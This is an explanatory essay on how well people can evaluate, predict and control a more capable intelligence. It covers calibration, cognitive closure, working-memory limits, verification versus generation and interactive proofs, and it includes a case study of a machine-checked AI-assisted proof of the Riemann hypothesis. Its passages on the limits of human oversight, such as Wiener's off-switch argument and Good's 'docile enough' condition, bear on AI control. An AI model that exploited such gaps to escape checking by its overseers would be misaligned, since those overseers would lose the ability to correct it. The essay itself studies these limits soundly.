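# Epistemic humility about human cognitive limits when facing a more capable intelligence

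## What is epistemic humility, and what makes an intelligence more capable than ours?

Epistemic humility means recognising the limits of one's knowledge and abilities and being willing to adjust one's confidence and conduct to match. Philosophers mostly discuss it as a virtue of ordinary life, such as when people argue with colleagues or decide when to consult a doctor. It is harder to practise when facing a more capable intelligence, meaning an agent that reliably outperforms the people facing it at a stated range of cognitive tasks. Those people may not know whether the agent's work is good, what it will do next, or how to stop it, and they may also misjudge how little they know about each.

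In 1951, Alan Turing said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Turing seems to have meant wounded pride, which differs from epistemic humility because a person's pride can be hurt without the person getting any better at judging what they know.

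### Owning a limitation

In *Intellectual Humility*, Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015) give an account of epistemic humility that fits the problem well. They call the trait intellectual humility and define it as being properly attentive to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. The limitations can be gaps in knowledge, a bad memory, a skill one never learned, or a habit of jumping to conclusions. Being attentive means that a limitation comes to mind when it is relevant, and not otherwise.

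Owning a limitation takes more than being aware of it. The four philosophers describe a department chair, newly promoted to associate dean, who recognises that he is terrible at calculating budgets but blames his staff or the recession when he drastically overspends. Someone who owns a limitation believes they have it and attributes its bad results to it. They also admit it to others, care about it, and feel regret but not hostility when it shows.

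Epistemic humility requires people to act on accurate beliefs about their own beliefs, as well as hold them. Whitcomb and colleagues argue that holding them is not enough, giving the example of a man who correctly thinks his opinions on current affairs are unjustified but still holds forth on politics and bristles when anyone questions him. Similarly, a supervisor who says "I can't really check this" and then signs it off has an accurate belief but does not act on it.

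Humility does not require a low opinion of oneself. On the limitations-owning account, it lies between arrogance and servility, and a person can be servile either by dwelling on their limitations or by failing to notice their strengths. Whitcomb and colleagues imagine a student who keeps quiet in class because she wrongly thinks she has nothing to offer. She needs more proper pride, and telling her to be humbler would be odd. They also point out that the same fact is often both a limitation and a strength. Someone whose memory ranks at the 95th percentile has a worse memory than about 5% of people and a better one than about 95%, and a consistent person accepts both. A player who admits that a chess program beats her every time need not think less of her ability to read a contract.

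Deference means adopting another's judgement in place of one's own. Whitcomb and colleagues also predict that humble people will defer more to those who lack their limitation, in situations where that limitation is relevant. The bad budgeter should listen to the accountant about the budget, but he has no special reason to accept the accountant's view on which courses to teach. They consider the prediction plausible but say that nobody had yet verified it by experiment. A person can have meek manners and still hold reckless beliefs, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a related distinction between epistemic humility and social modesty, according to a glossary page on the forum LessWrong.

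Epistemic humility also differs from scepticism. A thoroughgoing sceptic doubts that anyone knows much of anything, while a limitation is specific, so someone who cannot read an X-ray can still count. In *Intellectual humility doesn't require us to be open to absolutely anything*, Rabinowitz describes the virtue as a heightened awareness of one's own fallibility and denies that it obliges anyone to treat every claim as a live possibility.

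### How sure is sure enough?

The usual test of whether humble people have fitted their confidence to their limits is calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines a judge as calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of true propositions among those assigned a given probability equals that probability. Someone who rates a hundred statements at 80% is calibrated if 80 of them are true, overconfident if only 70 are, and underconfident if 95 are. A single miss doesn't show poor calibration, because a calibrated person who says 80% expects to be wrong one time in five.

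A person can be knowledgeable without being well calibrated, and vice versa. In a made-up example, three people answer the same hundred yes-or-no questions and say how sure they are of each answer. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better.

| | Right answers | Stated confidence | Brier score |
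|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50 | 50% on every question | 0.250 |
| Ben | 75 | 90% on fifty questions (45 right), 60% on the other fifty (30 right) | 0.165 |
| Carla | 75 | 99% on every question | 0.245 |

Anna guesses as if tossing a coin and admits it, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her answers are not useful. Ben is also calibrated, but he knows some of the answers and can tell which of his are shaky. Carla gets as many answers right as Ben, but her score is barely better than Anna's because she claims near-certainty.

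Most people in experiments are overconfident like Carla, but less so. Lichtenstein and colleagues, reviewing the research up to 1976, found overconfidence in most tasks. When subjects gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside. Weather forecasters did much better when forecasting the weather. They had years of practice at giving daily probabilities and could check the results the next day. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1977 experiment in which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people whether each of 12 children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. Only 53% of the judgements were correct. Across that series of experiments, the book reports, people were 65 to 70% confident when they were right about half the time, which is little better than guessing.

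People judging a more capable mind have trouble measuring their calibration, because they need to find out which statements were true. They can check a weather forecast the next day, but they can't check a long argument that nobody can follow in the same way, so they may have no track record from which to learn how far off they were. The same standard of calibration applies whether a person is 95% sure that a powerful machine will cause disaster or 95% sure that it won't.

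### More capable at what?

A pocket calculator is more capable than any human at long division and useless for nearly everything else. This comparison is easy to understand because it names a task. Comparisons become confusing when people talk about intelligence in general.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. He says there is no evidence for a line that ranks an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel from dimmest to brightest. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, yet nobody thinks squirrels are more intelligent than we are. Kelly also argues from engineering that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a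 specialist would.

Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post in reply, leaves open whether intelligence has many dimensions but denies that Kelly's conclusion follows if it does. Its example is playing center field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, and hitting with both accuracy and power. Every major-league center fielder is vastly better at the job than the post's author because they beat him at each component. Someone who scores higher on every component comes out ahead however the components are weighted, so nobody needs to agree on a single scale. On this view, a superintelligence only has to outperform us, and it need not resemble us or be unlimited.

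A commenter on the post objected that we know the component skills of playing center field but have no such list for intelligence. That seems right, and it is a good reason to write the list before making the comparison. We only need to compare performance on the tasks that matter for the purpose. If the question is whether a person can oversee a machine that designs drugs, those are the tasks involved in designing and testing drugs, and it hardly matters that the machine can't find acorns.

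But the baseball argument works cleanly only when one side wins everywhere, and real cases are more mixed. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against measuring intelligence on a single scale. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The number of possible goals and environments is enormous, and there is no principled way to weight them. So if one scoring model puts a system's general intelligence at 3.56, another model that is about as plausible will give a very different number. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. They also expect it to sometimes make errors, in the middle of excellent work, that few humans would make.

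This makes such a system harder to judge than a person. We routinely infer one human ability from another, so we assume that a colleague who can do calculus can also count. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against drawing conclusions about a strange intelligence's other abilities from a bizarre failure or a brilliant success on one task. Confidence in it therefore has to rest on evidence about the task at hand, which takes much more work to gather than a general impression.

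AI in December 2026 fits their description fairly well. The best systems outperform human experts in parts of mathematics, where they have settled problems that specialists had worked on for decades without success, sometimes with proofs that nobody has fully read. Their performance elsewhere is uneven, and they are less reliable at open-ended research, among other things. Kelly's trade-off argument is much weaker now that one general-purpose model can both prove theorems and write software very well, but his point about the missing scale still holds.

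A superintelligence, a more distant prospect, is an intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term roughly this meaning in his 2014 book. A little of the weighting problem remains, because somebody has to decide which exceptions to "nearly all" are too minor to count. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such an all-round superior intelligence is the likely outcome, and expect humans to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine minds work differently.

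For most purposes, a simpler notion is enough. The capability gap is the difference in ability between an overseer and the system they oversee, measured on a stated task. If a model solves 90 of 100 problems and the person overseeing it solves 40, the gap for that person on that set is 50 percentage points. The gap may shrink if the overseer has a computer and a free week, and on a different task the overseer may outperform the model.

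### Evaluating, predicting and controlling

An agent that is worse at a task than another may still be able to evaluate, predict or control the more capable agent. Evaluating means judging whether an output or action is good. Predicting means saying beforehand what the other agent will do, and controlling means keeping its actions within bounds one has set.

Some months after a hip replacement, a patient can judge quite well whether the operation succeeded, because she knows whether she can walk without pain. But she could not have predicted the surgeon's steps. She had some control, since she could refuse the operation or pick another surgeon, but she could not redirect the scalpel while unconscious. Her judgment of the result is also incomplete, because she can't tell whether the implant will wear out early or whether another technique would have served her better.

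Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines can and do transcend some of their designers' limitations. His evidence was modest by present standards: checkers programs that learned from past games could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, using tactics that nobody had foreseen.

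Wiener thought people might well be able to understand any machine they built, sooner or later. But he worried that a machine could finish its task long before anyone understood how it worked, so human criticism would come too late to be useful. This lack of time is a serious limit even if people could eventually understand every machine.

Wiener also argued that an off switch does not amount to control. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles but falls over because he gets no information about where his limbs are. In the same way, people may be able to stop a machine but not know until too late that they should. Wiener's example was a bottle factory that runs at maximum productivity until its owner is bankrupted by bottles he cannot sell. He concluded that where people can't intervene in time, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they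 really want.

Five years later I. J. Good, a former colleague of Turing's, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good was humble about the later machines, writing in the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He was much surer about the first one, and the abstract opens by stating flatly that human survival depends on building it early.

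Good's best-known sentence calls the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that humanity need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how ...". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote this condition in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. An article on Gizmodo notes that people who quote Good almost always omit it, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's quotation ends just before it.

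Omitting this condition is strange because it contains most of the difficulty. Good proposes that people learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. They would then have to judge whether its advice was sound and its docility genuine, and the machine would know more than they did about both.

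## Are there things the human mind cannot understand at all?

Good hoped that people would learn from the machine how to control it, which assumes that they could understand what it taught them. They might fail only because the lesson was too long for their attention, in which case more time or a better teacher would help. But some philosophers think there are truths that no human could grasp, however much time or teaching they had. Colin McGinn called this cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts could never enable it to grasp that property or theory.

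### The argument from other animals

The usual argument for closure is short:

1. Human minds depend on brains, which are organs that evolved to help our ancestors survive and reproduce.
2. Every other species has a mind that cannot grasp some truths.
3. Nothing in our evolution suggests that we are the exception.

So there are probably truths that human minds cannot grasp.

The linguist Noam Chomsky's stock example for the second premise is a maze in which a rat must turn at the prime-numbered forks (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on). Rats can learn many mazes, but they will never learn this one because they cannot form the concept of a prime number. Chomsky separates problems, which humans could solve in principle, from mysteries, which the makeup of our minds prevents us from solving. He also thinks we are lucky to have limits, because the built-in structure that shuts out some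 ideas is what lets us reach others. In his view, a mind without that structure would have no limits but would achieve nothing.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human thought has limits without relying on the premise about evolution. As Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) recount in *The end of science?*, he held that any finite thinking system has a structure that restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". He called the idea of a mind without such bounds incoherent. If he was right, there would also be thoughts a superintelligence couldn't think, though perhaps not the same ones we can't.

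A weakness of the animal argument is that no other species writes, does mathematics or runs laboratories, and these abilities might make a difference. Boudry and his co-authors imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists who visited the earth 40,000 years ago and reasoned much as Chomsky does. The visitors would have concluded that humans could never understand curved space-time or quantum mechanics, because human brains evolved among medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity. They would have been wrong, although our brains have hardly changed since.

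That story is a good reason to be wary of predicting a particular limit. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that at least one truth is beyond our understanding, which still seems more likely than not. But that general conclusion doesn't identify which truths are beyond us or show whether any of them matter to us.

### McGinn's example

McGinn argued that some natural property of the brain, which he called P, explains how the brain produces consciousness, and that the human mind cannot grasp P. In his view, introspection cannot reveal P because it acquaints us with our experiences but not with how they depend on the brain. Studying the brain cannot reveal it either, because our senses present the brain as a thing in space with spatial parts, and he thought no spatial property could make the link between the brain and consciousness intelligible.

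Scientists often infer what they can't see from what they can, so McGinn also needed to rule out discovering P by inference. He argued that we form theoretical concepts by extending what we observe. For instance, we get the idea of a molecule by thinking of a very small object. Extending our observations of the brain will only give us more physical concepts, and these will be enough to explain the physical data, so we will never have a reason to introduce P.

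Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn confuses two kinds of failure. People might be unable to produce the true theory of something, or they might have the true theory but be unable to grasp it intuitively. Physicists have the second problem with quantum superposition, roughly the idea that a particle can be in two places at once. They can calculate very accurately what particles will do, but the idea remains baffling. Boudry and colleagues add the example of the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Mathematicians can work out how many faces and edges it has, though probably none of them can picture one.

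The distinction is a good one. It shows that we can't conclude we will never have a theory of consciousness just because thinking about it makes our heads spin. McGinn sometimes argued that way, especially in his 1993 book, which is Vlerick and Boudry's main target. But his 1989 argument is about how we form concepts, not about bewilderment, so it has to be answered differently.

A better answer is that McGinn's main premise looks false. Quantum mechanics relies on probability amplitudes, complex numbers whose squared magnitudes give the chances of each result, and nobody arrived at these by imagining a smaller version of something they had seen. McGinn concedes that our mathematical concepts don't seem tied to perception or introspection. He also suggests that a mind that formed all its concepts this way might solve the problem easily. If humans already form some concepts this way, he needs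 to explain why we could never form the right one, and he doesn't do so convincingly.

None of this shows that we can solve the problem. Vlerick and Boudry say in a footnote that they have not established that the human mind is open to everything, only that McGinn's argument fails. Fodor didn't take a side in "Too hard for our kind of mind", his review of McGinn's collected papers in the *London Review of Books*. He wrote that pessimists point to a long record of failure, while optimists point out that problems that looked hopeless have sometimes been solved when somebody had a good idea. He thought nobody had yet had one about consciousness.

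### Naming what we cannot know

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals. A monkey can't ask a question about electrons, so it isn't baffled by them, but people can ask how brains produce consciousness and argue about what would count as an answer. Dennett thought this ability changes our prospects of finding one. In a passage that Boudry and colleagues quote, he wrote that if you frame a question and declare it unanswerable, you "set in motion the very process that might well prove you wrong".

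McGinn had already replied to this in 1989, arguing that being able to see a problem doesn't guarantee being able to solve it. He imagined a mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has sensed, as the philosopher David Hume believed ours to be. This mind could notice that a gas in a sealed container presses harder as it gets hotter, and wonder why. It could never find out, because the explanation involves molecules and it can't form the idea of anything too small to perceive.

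This is logically right, but McGinn had to invent the mind. His only real example is children, who often understand a question before they can understand the answer, but they outgrow this. We know of no creature, except possibly humans, that can state a question clearly and is permanently unable to answer it. Dennett's objection therefore weakens the argument as it applies to questions people can ask, but not as it applies to questions we can't formulate.

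People can refer to a truth without understanding it, so naming a truth beyond human grasp does not by itself make closure self-refuting. McGinn identifies P only as whatever property of the brain explains consciousness, just as a detective can talk about "the murderer" without knowing who it is.

The claim that a particular problem is beyond human understanding is hard to justify. Boudry and colleagues point out that McGinn would need to know what consciousness is like, how the human mind is built, and why a mind built that way cannot understand consciousness, yet his own theory implies that people cannot have much of this knowledge. He would also have to rule out every combination of tools that people might ever invent. They think this makes his position far less modest than it sounds.

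People can sometimes prove that a task is impossible. In 1837 the mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that there is no general method for dividing an angle into three equal parts with only compasses and an unmarked ruler. He could prove this because geometers had an exact list of what those two tools can do, and because he could use algebra, which is not on the list. We have no such list for human thought, and we can only study human thought by using it. McGinn proposed a start on such a list with his conjecture that people understand things only by breaking them into elements that combine according to laws. Boudry and colleagues consider this speculative and barely connected to current cognitive science.

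A well-calibrated person might be fairly confident that something is beyond human understanding, but should be much less confident about any particular example. Arias Domínguez (2019) reports in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta* that McGinn himself acknowledges that his thesis offers an intuition and is not properly an argument.

### Any computation, given enough paper

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view, arguing in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind can. Asked about consciousness in an interview, he said that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery", as quoted in Scientific American's *Is science infinite*. The words "worth understanding" make this claim hard to refute, because he could say that anything that stayed a mystery forever wasn't worth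 understanding. According to the same article, the astronomer Martin Rees disputed Deutsch's optimism at a meeting on consciousness.

The best support for Deutsch comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing analysed how a clerk calculates with pencil and paper. At each step the clerk looks at one symbol, finds the rule that applies, writes or erases something, and moves to a neighbouring symbol. Turing argued that every calculation by fixed rules breaks down into steps like these. He also showed that one machine taking such steps can imitate any other, if given a description of it.

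Someone with enough paper and time can carry out any computation that a computer can, because a person can follow the same steps. If a superintelligence is a computer program, that person could run it by hand. Turing proved that no program can solve certain problems, but that limit applies to the machine as well as the person. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, which can do only what their gears allow, while humans with their tools are more like general-purpose computers.

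Carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese. Someone who ran a superintelligence by hand would likewise be copying symbols without knowing what they meant. Deutsch could reply that understanding is also a computation, so human brains can perform it too. But that needs a separate argument, because the brain of the person running the superintelligence performs only the small steps, and most of the computation is on paper.

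McGinn rejects the idea that any creature with reason can come to grasp any concept. His counterexample is someone blind from birth, who can't grasp what it is like to see red, even though the experience isn't complicated. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person lacks knowledge of a fact or only an experience. On either view, working through more computations on paper doesn't seem to supply what is missing.

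Even where universality holds, it puts no limit on how long the work takes. For example, if someone tests a design under every combination of a set of yes-or-no variables, each extra variable doubles the number of tests.

| Variables | Combinations | A person checking one a second | A computer checking a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes | a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 34 years | 1 second |
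| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 1.15 billion billion | 37 billion years | 37 years |

The 34-year figure assumes the person never sleeps. A clever person would look for a pattern that rules out most of the combinations at once, but such a pattern often exists, not always. Doing an AI's calculations by hand would take even longer. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does about 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce each word or part of a word, which would take a person doing one per second more than 6,000 years.

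The computer also gets stuck, at about twice as many variables. More capable minds run out of time too, but a person facing one runs out first, which is what matters to that person.

### About four things at once

Psychologists have measured some of the limits that make people slow. Working memory holds the information a person is using at the moment, such as the digits of a phone number while dialling. In 1956 George Miller put its capacity at about seven items. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed the later evidence and argued that the underlying limit is closer to four, because people raise their scores by silently repeating items or grouping them.

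Cowan counts in chunks, meaning sets of items that a person's long-term memory already ties together. The letters FBICBSIBMIRS are twelve items to someone who doesn't know the abbreviations, but four to an American who spots the FBI, CBS, IBM and the IRS. To find the true limit, experimenters have to prevent people from regrouping or rehearsing the items. Some show a large array too briefly to rehearse, and others make people repeat a single word aloud while they memorise a list. Experimenters also look for the point where errors or response times suddenly jump. Across these methods, Cowan found averages of three to five chunks, with individuals ranging from two to six.

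A later experiment by Chen and Cowan, described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, supports measuring memory capacity in chunks. When the experimenters blocked silent rehearsal, people recalled about three chunks, regardless of the length of the list or whether the chunks were single words or well-learned pairs of words.

The figure of four varies with the material, though. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reviews evidence that people recall about eight digits and nearly six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes. Rehearsal may explain some of the difference, since digits are easy to say under one's breath. All of these numbers are small, although researchers still disagree about how to define and measure the limit.

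Understanding usually requires relating things as well as holding them in mind. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested how many variables people can relate at once by asking them to interpret statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the others. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* describes a later version of the task, about buying cakes. People might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that preference might be stronger for chocolate cakes than carrot cakes. This difference between the flavours might be larger when the cakes have icing, and how much larger might depend on whether they are low-fat.

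When each variable has two settings, a graph of a four-way interaction has 16 bars, and a graph of a five-way interaction has 32. Most readers will lose track with only four variables. Interpreting these interactions is a suitable task because nobody can do it by looking at one or two variables at a time.

*How much information is too much information?* (University of Queensland, 2005) reports an experiment in which 30 academics had to complete descriptions of bar graphs. Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions people did no better than chance. Comments on the four-way problems included "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". The participants' confidence fell along with their performance, which is encouraging because it means they had some idea that the problems were too hard for them.

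Graeme Halford, who led the study, went further and said that we would not be able to understand a world with five dimensions. That doesn't follow from his experiment. Mathematicians routinely work in spaces with five or infinitely many dimensions by using algebra to handle a few relations at a time. Halford's earlier work seems more accurate. *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) describes the limit as a soft one, which people get around by splitting a problem into steps or by treating several variables as one.

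Both methods have a drawback. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of speed, which relates distance to time. A driver who reads the speed off a dial has only one variable to think about, but can't tell from the dial how the speed would change if the same trip took twice as long. To work that out, the driver has to think about distance and time again.

### What each limit would mean

If a machine's plan depended on a concept that humans cannot grasp, no explanation would enable people to understand it, and they could judge the plan only by other means, such as its results. They would also have trouble recognizing that the concept was beyond them, because the confusion would feel much like that of starting a hard course, and a bad argument can be baffling too. So if a system's developers or the system itself claim that its reasons are beyond human understanding, they need to provide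 evidence, as they would for any other claim.

A more capable mind may also be unable to understand some of the things that people cannot. McGinn thought that our descendants would still be stumped by consciousness, however large their frontal lobes grew, as long as they formed concepts the same way we do. An AI that learned its concepts from human writing might share some of our blind spots, though nobody knows whether it would.

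If the machine gave people a true theory that nobody found intuitive, they could still use it and test it, as physicists do with quantum mechanics. Boudry and colleagues observe that an experienced physicist can often sense that a conclusion is wrong before finding the mistake, while a beginner has to trust the mathematics. With the machine's theory, even expert overseers would lack that sense and would have to trust the mathematics.

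The limits of time and memory are less mysterious, but people will run into them far more often. Someone can retrace any single step of a machine's computation but never get through them all, so they have to choose which steps to look at. Halford warned that people who face too many variables at once may simplify the task by ignoring some of them, and so make the wrong decision.

Suppose an AI recommends a drug that is dangerous only for older patients with weak kidneys who take a high dose, use a certain blood-pressure medicine and carry a particular gene. A reviewer who considers these factors two at a time may find nothing wrong and believe they have checked the drug. No one in Halford's experiment could reliably have held that five-way relation in their head. But a table of all the combinations has only 32 rows, so a careful reviewer could read it in a few minutes, provided somebody knew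 which five variables to include.

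## Can people check a result they do not understand?

The reviewer of the AI's drug could have read all 32 rows of the table in a few minutes, but might never have worked out which five variables to put in it. Computer scientists often contrast verification, which means establishing that a given answer is correct, with generation, which means coming up with the answer. For some problems, verification is far easier. If it were always much easier, people could leave generation to a more capable intelligence and check the answers themselves.

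### Factoring and multiplying

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking that 83 × 97 does takes less than a minute. The difference is much greater for larger numbers. In 2020 a team of computer scientists factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number from a public challenge, using computation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. Their answer was a pair of 125-digit numbers. Multiplying these by hand takes 15,625 one-digit multiplications and a lot of addition. A patient person could check the answer this way within a few days, without knowing anything about the team's method, which relies on advanced algebra.

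In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square or cube. "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is in NP because a computer can quickly check that 83 divides 8,051. "Is there a route through these 50 towns shorter than 2,000 kilometres?" is also in NP because anyone can add up the legs of a proposed route. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it.

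The definition covers only "yes" answers. Someone who reports that no route is shorter than 2,000 kilometres may have no short proof to offer. The claim that a plan has no dangerous flaw has the same problem. Finding one flaw would disprove it, but a long search that finds none doesn't prove it.

### Questions the prover cannot predict

A checker can sometimes establish claims like these by asking questions. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, decides at random whether to swap them, shows them again and asks him whether she did. If the balls are identical, he can only guess, and he will be right half the time. His chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. So after 20 correct answers she can be confident that the balls differ, though she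 still can't see how.

This works only if her choices are random and he can't see them, so it would fail if there were a mirror behind her. It also shows slightly less than he told her, because he could give 20 correct answers by using a scratch to tell the balls apart.

Procedures like this are called interactive proofs, and IP is the class of problems they can handle. For these problems, a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a checker who has little time but can make random choices, and a dishonest prover will almost always fail. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes every problem in NP, whether the answer to be proved is "yes" or "no", and many problems that seem harder, such as working out which player can force a win from a given position in the game Hex on a very large board. In 1990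 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that the two classes are the same (IP = PSPACE).

A counting problem illustrates the main idea. Suppose a prover states how many combinations of 60 yes-or-no variables break a safety rule written as an exact logical formula. A person could never test every combination one at a time.

1. The checker turns the rule into an algebraic expression that equals 1 for a combination that breaks it and 0 for any other. The prover's count should then equal the sum of this expression over all the combinations.
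2. The prover sends a short formula for how that sum depends on the first variable, with the other 59 already added up. The checker works out its values at 0 and at 1 and makes sure that they add up to the stated count.
3. The checker replaces the first variable with a large random number. The prover now has to justify the value that the formula gives there, by sending a similar formula for the second variable.
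4. After 60 rounds every variable has been replaced by a number. The checker works out the original expression once and compares the result with the prover's last value.

If the count is wrong, the prover has to send a wrong formula in the first round. Two different short formulas agree at only a few points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. The random number will almost certainly miss those points, so the prover must then defend another false value. This repeats each round until the checker calculates the last value directly. The arithmetic has to wrap around at a large prime number, as hours do on a clock. If no variable appears more than ten times in the rule, and the random numbers come from a range larger than the number of combinations, a false count will pass less than once in a million billion attempts. When the prover's count is zero and passes, the checker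 knows that no combination breaks the rule.

So a weak checker can verify some answers that she could never work out herself, even if she has no reason to trust the prover who supplies them. This is probably the most encouraging result in the theory of checking. But the theorem assumes that the prover can do the calculations, which may take an enormous amount of computing, and it applies only to questions with an exact formula. Debate between AI systems is a proposal for extending the idea to questions in ordinary language.

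### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that all the points where the function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude, the company's AI model.

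Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code instead of a readable paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, which comes with a program that checks whether every step follows from the rules. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, volunteers counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and Alpöge admitted he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. His short note on the ideas behind it didn't help other experts much. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes one of them as saying, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

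Alpöge first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, but later admitted he was joking. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages but doesn't explain where that figure comes from. Someone reading 60,000 pages at two minutes a page, about the speed for a novel, would finish in 50 weeks of 40 hours each. Nobody can check mathematics that fast, and at an hour a page it would take 30 years.

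Checking a proof may take longer than an hour a page. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, several mathematicians spent two months checking it before a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, according to Anthropic's announcement of a Lean proof of the same theorem. Wiles's corrected proof ran to 129 pages. At 129 pages every two months, checking 60,000 pages would take about 78 years.

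The Lean and Mathlib communities, who develop the Lean language and its main library of mathematics, took one day to assess the proof. They wrote in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had "full confidence" in it. They applied four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published eight days earlier.

| What they had to establish | How they did it | Machine or people? |
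|---|---|---|
| The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement in Mathlib | People |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof | Machine |
| The code proves that statement and not some other | Two programs compared the theorem in the code with Mathlib's statement | Machine |
| Every step of the proof is valid | Several proof checkers accepted the exported proof | Machine |

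Compiling the code mainly required a big enough computer. The comparison was necessary because names in code can mislead. An author could define something trivial and name it "RiemannHypothesis", and a proof of it would still compile. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and depends only on Mathlib, and the two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

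The step-by-step checking was surprisingly quick. Andrew Sutherland of MIT reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) that one checker went through the full proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took nearly 28 minutes on 80 threads. Sutherland ran the checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, which might raise doubts about their independence. He published the files and commands so that anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the work, and several people did their own checks independently.

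Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that its compact edition has about 76,000 lines and that six proof checkers accepted it. The Chinese news report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) estimates that this corresponds to under 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, by scaling down a figure of 250,000 pages that Alpöge had made up. The same calculation with 60,000 pages gives only about 310, which is probably too low because compact code packs more into each line. Rubinstein's draft guide to the proof is already 265 pages long and leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved.

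A readable proof isn't necessarily easier to trust. On the same day as Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI and meant to prove the same result. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that within hours, readers had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, that a proof also has to be intelligible and give people insight. Buzzard himself remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett, 2026). These are good reasons to want a better proof, but not to doubt the theorem. People now have better grounds for believing the Riemann hypothesis than for believing many results in journals, and almost none of those grounds come from following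 the argument.

### The part a person has to read

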